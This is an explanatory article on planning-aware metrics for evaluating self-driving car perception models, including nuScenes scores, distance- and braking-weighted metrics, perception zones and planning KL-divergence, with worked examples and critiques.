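# Planning-aware evaluation of perception models in autonomous vehicles and what it teaches

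## How a self-driving car sees and plans, and how its perception is usually scored

Planning-aware evaluation tests the perception model of a self-driving car. The perception model turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of the objects around the car, each with a position, size, heading and speed. A second component, the planner, uses that list, a map and the route to choose the car's path and speed. Public benchmarks mostly compare the list with labels drawn by people and count the disagreements. A planning-aware metric weights each disagreement by how much it affects the driving, so an error that would make the car brake unnecessarily, or fail to brake when it should, counts more than one that leaves the planner's choice unchanged.

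In the traditional design, the planner gets all its information about traffic from the detector. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) points out that the planner will not brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

### From sensors to steering

The traditional design divides driving among separate modules that run in a fixed order. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the steps below, but treats tracking as part of perception.

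1. Sensing: cameras supply images, LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed.
2. Localisation: the car matches its readings to a stored map to fix the position of the ego vehicle, which is the engineers' name for the self-driving car itself.
3. Detection: a neural network finds objects in the sensor data and gives each one a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a three-dimensional box.
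4. Tracking: the software links boxes from one moment to the next, which gives each object a history and a speed.
5. Prediction: a forecasting module estimates where each object will go over the next several seconds.
6. Planning: the planner chooses a safe and comfortable path.
7. Control: the controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

Detection and tracking together form the perception model. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a working pipeline for a simulator that filters and tracks detections before they reach the planner. The detector gives every box a confidence score, and the pipeline discards boxes that score below 0.3. The tracker makes a crude estimate of speed by dividing the distance between an object's last two positions by the time between them. If the box around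 a parked car shifts by 10 cm between two scans 0.05 seconds apart, the tracker gives the car a speed of 2 m/s. Only objects that the tracker has followed for four consecutive frames reach the planner, so a box that flickers can count as a correct detection in every frame where it appears and still never affect how the car drives.

Engineers like the modular design because they can improve one module at a time and trace a fault to its origin. But errors pass from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light, a small classification error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Separate development also lets a team tune its detector to a detection score that has little to do with planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness among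 the main reasons for trying another design.

That other design is the end-to-end model, a single system that learns to turn sensor data into driving actions. Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Guan and colleagues use the term "end-to-end" broadly, for any system whose training aims at the final driving output. Many such systems still produce object boxes, maps and forecasts along the way, so one can still ask how an error in the object list affects the plan.

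### Counting detection errors

Evaluators score a detector against a ground truth, the labelled objects they treat as correct. A reported object that does not exist is a false positive, and a real object the detector did not report is a false negative, or a miss.

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a reported box and a labelled box count as the same object. Many benchmarks use intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a benchmark whose *3d detection* task requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. If a detector places the box of a 4.5 m long car 0.6 m too far forward, the IoU is 3.9/5.1, or 0.76, which still passes. If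 it places the box of a 0.6 m wide pedestrian 0.6 m too far to the side, the boxes do not overlap, and the error counts as both a miss and a false positive.

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose a scene holds ten cars and the detector reports twelve, nine of which match real cars. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and recall is 9/10, or 0.9. A stricter confidence threshold might remove two of the three false boxes and one of the true ones, which would raise precision to 8/9 and lower recall to 8/10. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes.

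A planner uses the list of detections above a single confidence threshold, and mAP does not describe that list. Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and nearly doubled its output, from 143,012 boxes to 277,291, on a test set with about 122,000 labelled objects in range. A planner that accepted all the extra boxes would steer around many objects that don't exist, yet the mAP rose by 0.031. Low-confidence boxes fall at the far end of the precision-recall curve, where they can add recall but cannot reduce the precision the detector reached at higher thresholds.

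### The nuScenes dataset and its detection score

Much of this research relies on *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset collected with two cars in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, captured by six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. Annotators labelled two frames per second, drawing 1.4 million boxes around objects. The team picked the scenes by hand to include dense traffic, construction sites, jaywalkers and other difficulties. An average labelled frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

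The nuScenes detection test covers ten object classes and does without IoU for matching. A reported object matches a real one if their centres lie close enough on the ground, and the test applies four limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. It computes AP for each class at each limit and averages the forty values:

mAP = (1/40) × Σ AP(class, limit)

A car reported 1.5 m from its true position counts as a hit at two of the limits, and as both a miss and a false positive at the other two.

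Five error terms then describe the quality of the boxes that match within 2 m. Translation error is the distance between the centres in metres. Scale error is 1 minus the IoU after the evaluator has aligned the two boxes. Orientation error is the difference in heading, in radians, and velocity error is the difference in velocity, in metres per second. Attribute error is the share of wrong attributes, such as "sitting" for a standing pedestrian. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines all five with mAP:

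NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The sum runs over the five error terms, so mAP carries half of the weight in the score and the error terms together carry the other half. For a detector with an mAP of 0.5 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the mAP part is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80 = 3.55. The NDS is (2.5 + 3.55)/10 = 0.605.

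The table shows this case alongside two real detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared, the LiDAR-only PointPillars and the camera-only MonoDIS.

| | Worked case | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.500 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Translation error (m) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Scale error | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Orientation error (rad) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
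| Attribute error | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.605 | 0.453 | 0.384 |

The two real detectors are level on mAP, but their NDS differs by 0.069. The velocity term accounts for 0.068 of that because the differences in the other four terms happen to cancel. Including velocity in the score is useful for driving, since a planner needs to know how fast things move. But the formula caps each error at 1, so MonoDIS would have received the same NDS if its velocity error had been 15 m/s. The averages also hide a difference that matters for cyclists' safety. PointPillars had an AP of 0.011 on bicycles, compared with 0.245 for MonoDIS, but made up for it with higher APs on cars and pedestrians.

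NDS remains the benchmark's main score. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains since 2019 and slower ones recently. It also notes that the benchmark added a planner-based metric in 2020, the planning KL-divergence, which compares the plan made from detections with the plan made from human labels. The conventional scores also apply to end-to-end models with a detection stage. *OmniScene* (2025) lists a well-known example, UniAD, with an mAP of 0.380 and an NDS of 0.498.

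The nuScenes test ignores objects beyond a set distance from the car. According to Deniz and Koçyiğit, the limit is 50 m for vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers, and 30 m for cones and barriers. The designers chose these limits; the *3D Object Detection* task of Argoverse, a rival benchmark, extends to 150 m. The test also leaves out some kinds of object at any distance. Annotators labelled debris and police cars in nuScenes, but neither is among the ten test classes. Missing debris in the car's lane therefore doesn't lower a detector's score, but correctly boxing a police car as a car does.

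### Equal scores, unequal danger

Suppose two detectors on the same street each find nine of the ten cars in range and report nothing false. The first misses a car parked at the kerb 50 m away, and the second misses a car stopped 15 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, and their AP is also the same if they give the same confidences to the cars they found.

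At 40 km/h the ego vehicle covers 15 m in about 1.4 seconds. Unless the second detector picks up the stopped car almost at once, the planner will not brake and the ego vehicle will hit it. The parked car is 4.5 seconds away and outside the ego vehicle's path, so the planner would probably have chosen the same speed and path if that car had been detected. If the parked car had been 51 m away, beyond the evaluation range for vehicles, the first detector would have had perfect recall.

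The example adapts one from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020), which compares a distant parked car with a car braking hard just in front. The paper makes the same point about false positives. mAP treats a phantom car directly ahead roughly the same as one 30 m behind, even though the first can trigger an emergency stop and the second is usually harmless.

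NDS does not fix this. Its five error terms apply only to matched boxes, so a missed car lowers the score only through mAP. The translation term also ignores direction. Placing a parked car 1 m too far along the kerb lowers the score as much as placing it 1 m too far towards the road, although the first error changes little and the second may put the car in the ego vehicle's path.

There is still a case for the plain count, because it needs no planner and so gives every laboratory the same result, whatever software drives the car. It also rests on a reasonable assumption that, over thousands of scenes, a detector that misses fewer objects will probably miss fewer dangerous ones. The assumption fails when two detectors distribute their errors differently, as PointPillars and MonoDIS did with bicycles. How often that happens, and how much it matters on the road, has to be measured because it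 cannot be worked out from the formulas.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, a system runs on recorded data, and its choices do not change what it sees next. If the planner decides to brake, the recording continues as though it had not. In closed-loop evaluation, each action changes the next observation, usually in a simulator, so a car that brakes late ends up closer to the obstacle. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists three things that open-loop tests cannot measure: errors that accumulate, interaction with other road users, and recovery from a mistake. Some tests mix the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the ego vehicle receives simulated views, but the other road users follow recorded paths and cannot react to it. Open-loop testing is appealing because it is fast. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes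 to compute their detection metrics and three days to test one detector in closed-loop driving. The weakness of open-loop testing showed on nuScenes, where, as Fong and colleagues recount, a planner that received only the ego vehicle's own past and present motion, and therefore no information about other traffic, beat planners with cameras, LiDAR and maps.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests of complete driving systems agree up to a point. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop planning score and a closed-loop driving score, although some methods ranked differently on the two. A perception score is a less direct measure of driving, because the planner that turns the object list into movement may ignore an error or amplify it. How can we score a perception error by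 its effect on driving, and does such a score predict driving better than mAP or NDS?

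## Weighting errors by distance, motion and braking effort

The simplest planning-aware metrics do not use a planner. They estimate how much an error matters from geometry and the laws of motion, using the detections, the labels, and the ego vehicle's position and speed. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, give two reasons for this choice. A learned planner's response depends on its design and training, so the same detector could score differently with different planners. A planner-based score is also hard to interpret, whereas an error of 20 cm has a plain physical meaning. The drawback is that the metric's designer has to decide in advance which errors matter, and by how much.

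### Distance from the ego vehicle's path

A planner needs the position of a parked car's near side to steer past the car, and the position of its rear bumper to stop behind it. IoU measures neither, so Deng and colleagues replaced it with the support distance error (SDE).

The evaluator draws a line through the centre of the ego vehicle in the direction of travel, and a second line through the same point at right angles to it. The lateral distance of an object is the shortest distance from its outline to the line of travel, and the longitudinal distance is the shortest distance from its outline to the crossing line. The evaluator works out both distances for the detected box and for the true outline, and keeps the larger of the two errors:

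SDE = max(|lateral error|, |longitudinal error|)

Deng and colleagues took the true outline from all the LiDAR points that the object reflected while it was in view, which trace its shape more closely than a labelled box. Suppose a detector draws a box 0.3 m too wide around a parked car that is 1.8 m wide. The IoU is 1.8/2.1, or 0.86, whichever side the extra width is on. The SDE is 0.3 m if the extra width is on the side facing the ego vehicle's path and zero if it is on the pavement side.

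A variant measures distance at later moments of the drive by moving the detected box along with the object's true motion and comparing it with the ego vehicle's actual position at that time. An error on a car that is far away now can therefore count if the ego vehicle passes close to it eight seconds later.

SDE measures the quality of a detected box, so it doesn't alone account for missed objects or false positives. Deng and colleagues built it into average precision by counting a detection as correct if its SDE is below 20 cm. They chose that limit because even human-labelled boxes differed from the LiDAR outlines by about 10 cm on average. The final score, SDE-APD, also weights each object by 1/d³, where d is its distance from the ego vehicle. An object 5 m away therefore counts 64 times as much as one 20 m away. The exponent of three favours near objects overall, whereas two would give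 near and far objects equal influence because the number of objects grows roughly with the square of the distance.

On Waymo's public dataset, changing the metric reversed the order of two LiDAR detectors. PV-RCNN scored higher than PointPillars on IoU-based average precision (0.797 to 0.720), but PointPillars scored higher on SDE-APD (0.817 to 0.808). PV-RCNN stayed ahead when the team applied the same distance weights to IoU-based matching, so the weights alone did not cause the reversal. As the team raised the exponent in the weights from zero, PointPillars gradually caught up, passing PV-RCNN when the exponent reached three.

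Deng and colleagues also looked at moments when an object's true outline, PV-RCNN's box for it, or both overlapped an enlarged box around the ego vehicle. The mean IoU was 0.90 whether one or both overlapped, but the mean SDE was 0.11 m when both did and 0.16 m when only one did. SDE therefore contains some information about possible contact that IoU lacks, although the test concerned overlapping shapes and involved no driving decision.

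The weight 1/d³ does not depend on direction or speed, so a car 10 m behind the ego vehicle and falling back gets the same weight as a stopped car 10 m ahead.

### Adding the object's motion

The Object Criticality Model does include motion. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assume that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their present velocity. From this they calculate three quantities: the distance between the two now, the distance at which they will pass each other, and the time until they do. Each quantity x becomes a score between 0 and 1, with a limit Z beyond which the score is zero:

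κ(x) = max(0, 1 − (x/Z)²)

The overall weight combines the scores for distance (d), passing distance (r) and time (t):

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

An object moving away keeps only its distance score. If any of the three scores is 1, the overall weight is also 1.

Because of this last property, the formula gives almost equal criticality weights to the two cars in the previous section, although one is stopped 15 m ahead in the lane and the other is parked at the kerb 50 m ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 km/h and the limits are 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, as in one of Ceccarelli and Montecchi's examples. The stopped car has a passing distance of zero, so its weight is 1. If the parked car is 3 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path, its distance score is 0, its passing score is 0.98 and its time score is 0.68, which gives an overall weight of 0.99. With tighter limits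 of 25 m, 5 m and 2 seconds, the parked car's weight falls to 0.64, which is still high for a car that the ego vehicle will drive past.

The weights then replace the plain counts in precision and recall. In the formulas below, κ is the weight calculated from the labels and κ′ is the weight calculated from the detector's estimates of position and speed.

Reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ over correct detections / Σ κ′ over all detections

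Safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′ over correct detections / Σ κ over all real objects

Suppose a scene holds three cars with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and a detector finds two of them and estimates their positions and speeds correctly. Its ordinary recall is 0.67 whichever car it misses. Its safety-weighted recall is 0.6/1.6, or 0.38, if it misses the most critical car, and 1.5/1.6, or 0.94, if it misses the least critical one. One weakness is that the recall formula uses κ′, so a detector can partly make up for a miss by reporting the cars it finds as closer than they are. The critical average precision is the area under the curve of weighted precision and recall.

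Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes validation set, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car, the ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations. When it could lie up to 4 m away, the ranking differed in 1,425. Many of the detectors were nearly tied, though. In one of the settings that changed the ranking most, the detector with the best ordinary score led a rival by 0.837 to 0.835 but trailed it by 0.877 to 0.881 on the weighted score. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise engineers to derive the limits from the car's intended use and choose the detector that scores best with them.

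### A zone in which errors count

An engineer cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best detector is good enough. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to weighted scores in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*. They propose replacing the scores with a perception zone in which the detector must perform well. Errors outside the zone do not count against safety.

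They call such a zone complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. A safety argument requires a complete zone but not a sound one, because including extra objects only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

Simple motion assumptions do not give a complete zone. If the evaluator assumes that two cars in neighbouring lanes will both brake in a straight line, they never touch, and the neighbour appears harmless. In reality either car could swerve. Topan and colleagues therefore consider every manoeuvre that both vehicles are physically able to make. A joint state z consists of the positions and motions of the two vehicles, and the zone is the set

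S = {z : some controls of the ego vehicle and some controls of the other vehicle lead from z to a collision within the time horizon}

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, computes this set. It starts from the states in which the vehicles are in contact and works backwards in time, solving a differential equation for a value that is negative wherever a collision is possible. The slow part of the computation happens once, in advance, so scoring a detection only requires looking up a value in the stored result.

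The designer can adapt the zone to a particular safety requirement. In the paper's example, a phantom vehicle (a false positive) must not cause the ego vehicle to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds, since unnecessary hard braking risks a rear-end collision. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 7.5 m during the delay and then needs 15²/(2 × 3.5), or 32.1 m, to stop at the braking limit. A stationary phantom straight ahead would therefore break the rule if it were less than about 40 m away.

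The full zone is larger than this because it includes steering and moving objects and assumes that both vehicles may steer towards each other. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, a follow-up, notes that the zones are typically larger than necessary and breaks them down by manoeuvre to shrink them. A generous zone suits a safety requirement but is less useful for finding the few errors that matter among thousands.

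### Treating "too far" as worse than "too near"

All the metrics so far give the same or nearly the same score to a car reported 0.6 m too close and a car reported 0.6 m too far away. But the first error makes the ego vehicle stop early, while the second may make it hit the car. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) developed Planning-aware Average Precision (P-AP) at the self-driving company TIER IV to build this asymmetry into the matching rule. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* presents the metric, which changes ordinary average precision in three ways.

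- An occlusion filter removes objects hidden behind other objects, on the grounds that they seldom affect the plan.
- The evaluator compares the nearest surface of the detected box with the nearest surface of the real object. If the detected surface is more than 0.5 m too far away, the detection does not count as a match. The figure of 0.5 m stands for the safety margin that planners usually keep.
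- Corner distance replaces centre distance. It is the average displacement of the four corners of the box, and the detection must keep it below limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m.

Corner distance penalises heading errors in proportion to the size of the object. If a detector rotates a box by 30 degrees about its centre, the centre distance stays at zero. The corners of a bicycle's box move by about 0.5 m, while those of a truck 10 m long and 2.5 m wide move by 2.7 m, which exceeds all four limits.

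Tanaka and colleagues checked the metric against driving in nuPlan, a planning benchmark with closed-loop simulation. They shifted the ground-truth objects by 0.6 m and gave them to a planner. The table shows the metric averaged over classes (P-mAP) and the driving score.

| Shift of the objects | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| Within 20 m, moved nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
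| Within 20 m, moved farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Beyond 20 m, moved farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For objects within 20 m, P-mAP separates the harmful shift from the harmless one, but mAP does not. In the last row, moving distant objects farther away barely affected the driving, yet P-mAP fell as much as it did for near objects. Tanaka and colleagues' own figures therefore do not support their claim that the metric represents the effect of distance well. The size of the shift also matters, because 0.6 m is just over the 0.5 m margin and a shift of 0.4 m would have passed the surface rule.

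The new rule greatly changed the ranking of real detectors. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, had the highest mAP on nuScenes at 68.4 but a P-mAP of 26.0. The LiDAR detector CenterPoint had an mAP of 56.3 and the highest P-mAP, 36.9. The occlusion filter warrants some caution because P-AP gives a detector no credit for finding a child behind a parked van, the kind of hidden object for which a careful driver slows down.

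### Braking and steering effort

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) weights an error by the braking or steering it would require. The required braking follows from basic physics. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary object at speed v from a distance R, and the system takes t seconds to react.

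1. During the reaction time the vehicle covers v·t, which leaves a gap of R − v·t.
2. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.
3. To stop just in time, the vehicle must use up the whole gap, so v²/(2a) = R − v·t.
4. Solving for a gives

a = v²/(2(R − v·t))

If the object moves at a steady speed, v is the closing speed. Kaul and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, and a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time. A phantom 40 m ahead then requires braking at 225/(2 × 35.5), or 3.2 m/s², and a missed car 25 m ahead requires 225/(2 × 20.5), or 5.5 m/s². If the miss lasts another half-second, the gap shrinks by 7.5 m and the required braking rises to 8.7 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. These figures are slightly too low, because R is measured to the centre of the object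 and the ego vehicle has to stop before the object's rear bumper.

The formula leads to separate metrics for phantoms and misses. Both apply to a track, meaning the run of frames in which the same error persists.

False Speed Reduction (FSR) scores a false positive by multiplying its average braking demand by its duration, giving a result in metres per second. One false positive in the paper lasted 12 seconds with an average demand of 1.46 m/s² and scored 17.5 m/s. Another had a demand of 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds and scored 9.5 m/s.

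Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) applies to misses and is the highest deceleration required at any moment of the miss, capped at 10 m/s². The calculation accounts for the missed object's acceleration, so a car braking ahead requires harder braking than one moving at a steady speed.

Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration the ego vehicle would need to steer clear of the object in the time available, and it applies to both kinds of error. For two cars 1.8 m wide and a safety margin of 0.5 m, the centres must be 2.3 m apart. If the object is straight ahead and the collision is 1.7 seconds away, 1.4 seconds remain after the reaction time, and the required acceleration is 2 × 2.3/1.4², or 2.3 m/s². Steering is often easier than braking. In one nuScenes scene, the detector missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. The MDR reached its cap, but the LEA was only about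 0.5 m/s², which corresponds to a gentle lane change.

Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to cars and trucks in the validation sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They tested CenterPoint, BEVFusion, and a Megvii detector combined with the AB3DMOT tracker. They counted a miss as critical if its MDR was at least 4 m/s² and a phantom as critical if its FSR was at least 2.5 m/s. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below these thresholds. The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes.

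| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Mean FSR (m/s) | 1.66 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Critical misses | 696 | 764 | 919 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but a higher total FSR, because its phantoms required more braking over their lifetimes. On Argoverse 2 their ranking was reversed. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but the largest number of critical misses. All three systems used a confidence threshold of 0.1, which is not equivalent across them, so this setting may explain part of the difference.

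FSR is useful for ranking phantoms, but its values are not realistic losses of speed. The worst phantom on nuScenes scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. The recorded car never brakes for the phantom, so the braking demand is calculated afresh in every frame, and a demand at the cap of 10 m/s² throughout a 20-second scene adds up to 200 m/s. The averaging also inflates scores, because Kaul and colleagues average only over frames with a positive demand and then multiply by the phantom's whole duration. A phantom that lasts 10 seconds but demands 4 m/s² in only one half-second frame scores 40 m/s, although braking in that frame would reduce speed by only 2 m/s.

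### Using the weights to filter detections

If the weights identify the objects that matter for driving, removing objects with low weights should not harm planning and might improve it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tested this in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, using two detectors on ten nuScenes sequences. They removed detections that had low weights under the Object Criticality Model and measured the effect with the planning KL-divergence, which is lower when detections and labels lead to similar plans.

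The mean divergence fell from 79.0 to 43.8 for the LiDAR detector REG, but only from 4.10 to 4.08 for the camera detector FCOS3D. The method is biased towards a positive result because the researchers chose the filter threshold that gave the lowest divergence on the same ten sequences. A threshold of zero removes nothing, so the best threshold could not do worse than no filter. The large drop for REG is still evidence that many of its detections were disturbing the planner needlessly.

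They also tried the reverse, keeping every detection with a high weight even if the detector had little confidence in it. This recovered a real bus in one scene and brought the plan closer to the correct one. Over all ten sequences, however, the best mean divergence for REG was 81.4, slightly worse than with the ordinary confidence threshold. The weight measures only how much an object would matter if it were real, so many of the objects kept this way did not exist, and the planner changed course for them.

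### How much the assumptions decide

These metrics take little computation, and anyone can check them by hand. An engineer who disagrees with a weight can see where it comes from and change it. But the choices strongly influence the results, and the collision gate in the study by Kaul and colleagues is the clearest example.

The braking formula covers only distance along the road, so it needs a separate test of whether the two vehicles could collide. Kaul and colleagues surround each vehicle with an ellipse that grows over time to cover the places it could reach, and they score an error only if the two ellipses overlap within five seconds. With the sideways acceleration they allow, each ellipse extends about 26 m to either side after five seconds, so an error can be scored even when the vehicles are on parallel courses 50 m apart. The test also takes no account of lanes or kerbs. The ellipses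 overlapped for 98% of the misses and 93% of the phantoms. About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were not in the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m.

The team also tried a tighter gate, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two boxes touch. It let through 2% of the misses and 1% of the phantoms on nuScenes. Misses rated critical or worse fell from 2,946 to 47, and phantoms with those ratings fell from 12,562 to 99. The tighter gate can overlook collisions that would follow from a later manoeuvre, so its smaller counts are not necessarily correct. But the counts change by a factor of 60 or more with the choice of gate, so they can't be used to measure danger on the road. The finding that most errors are below the thresholds is more reliable, since a stricter gate would only raise that share. Kaul and colleagues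 recommend the metrics for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying safety.

Hand-made rules also disagree about which objects are critical, so the results of an evaluation depend heavily on which rule the evaluator picks. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) compared six rules on 5.5 million labelled objects from simulated traffic that included accidents. Time to collision, which divides the distance by the closing speed, was right in 99% of the cases it flagged but found only 8% of the critical objects. Time to accident, which starts from the moment an evasive manoeuvre begins, found 97% of the critical objects, but only 8% of its warnings were correct. The best of the six rules reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.35, compared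 with 0.94 for a machine-learning model trained on the same data. This comparison favours the learned model, because the researchers made some of the labels by combining three of the six rules and tuned the model's decision threshold on the test data.

Each of these metrics also assumes a particular response from the car. MDR assumes that it brakes in a straight line, and the Object Criticality Model assumes that it continues at the same velocity. The braking formula gives a required deceleration of 5.5 m/s² for the missed car 25 m ahead, even if the planner was about to turn onto another road or had already started slowing for a red light.

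## Comparing the plan made from detections with the plan made from the truth

An evaluator can run a planner to see whether a perception error changes its plan, rather than assume how the car would respond. Philion and colleagues did this with the planning KL-divergence (PKL), the metric that nuScenes added in 2020. The evaluator runs one planner twice on the same scene, first with the labelled objects and then with the detected objects, and measures how much the two plans differ. The planner, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, determines how much distance, speed and direction matter, so nobody sets those weights by hand.

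### From two object lists to one number

The planner outputs probabilities for where the ego vehicle will be, rather than a single path. It divides the ground around the vehicle into squares 0.3 m wide and gives the probability that the vehicle will be in each square at fifteen future moments, a quarter of a second apart. The grid extends 60 m ahead, 17 m behind and 38.5 m to either side.

1. Train the planner on labelled objects. Its input is the position of every object over the past two seconds, together with three map layers: pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks. Training raises the probability of the squares that the recorded cars actually drove into.
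2. Run the trained planner on the labelled objects of a test scene.
3. Run it again on the detector's objects for the same scene.
4. For each future moment, calculate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Add up the divergences over all the moments, and average the totals over the test set.

For one scene at time t, with a horizon T, the score is

PKL = Σ D( p(position at t+Δ | labelled objects) ‖ p(position at t+Δ | detected objects) ), summed over 0 < Δ ≤ T

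The KL divergence D between two distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is large when Q gives very little probability to something that is likely under P.

A detector whose output matches the labels exactly scores zero with any planner, because both runs then have the same input. At the other extreme, Philion and colleagues used a small part of nuScenes to score a detector that reports nothing. Its mean score was 54.6 and its median was 13.1, with single frames ranging from 0.3 to 257. A few frames can therefore dominate the mean.

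### A case with three actions

Suppose the planner considers a single future moment and three actions: keep speed, slow down or stop. The road is clear, and with the labelled objects it gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The detector then reports a phantom car directly ahead, and the probabilities change to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The divergence is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.30) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.60) = 1.98 − 0.11 − 0.04 = 1.83 nats

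A phantom behind the ego vehicle barely changes the plan, so the divergence is about 480 times smaller. The table also includes a case where the detector misses a car stopped ahead, which swaps the two distributions from the first case.

| Error | Keep / slow / stop, labelled objects | Keep / slow / stop, detected objects | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom ahead | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 1.83 |
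| Phantom behind | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Missed car ahead | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 2.60 |
| Missed car ahead, less certain planner | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.09 / 0.05 | 1.64 |

In the last two rows, the most probable action is to keep going, which would end in a collision. But the score falls by more than a third between them because the probability of stopping rises from 1% to 5%. PKL thus depends heavily on the small probabilities the planner assigns, even when they don't change the car's most likely action.

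If a planner always returns one definite path, the KL divergence between its two plans is either zero or infinite. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-based scores because they require some randomness in the controller or the data. Li and Yang (2023) also object in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the score measures only how far the plan moved, not how much worse it became.

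### The assumptions that make it computable

Philion and colleagues start from a more ambitious measure of how the future of the whole traffic scene changes if the ego vehicle's perception is faulty and everyone else's is perfect. This requires a joint probability distribution over the positions of all road users at all future moments, which is too large to calculate, so they simplify it with three assumptions.

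- No road user receives new observations during the horizon. Everyone acts on what they knew at the start.
- Road users therefore move independently of one another, since nobody can see what the others do next. The joint probability becomes a product with one factor for each road user.
- The position of a road user at one moment is independent of its position at the other moments, so each factor splits again into one term per moment.

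The factors for the other road users are the same in both distributions, because only the ego vehicle's perception differs, so they cancel in the ratio P/Q. The logarithm turns the remaining product over moments into a sum, which is the PKL formula.

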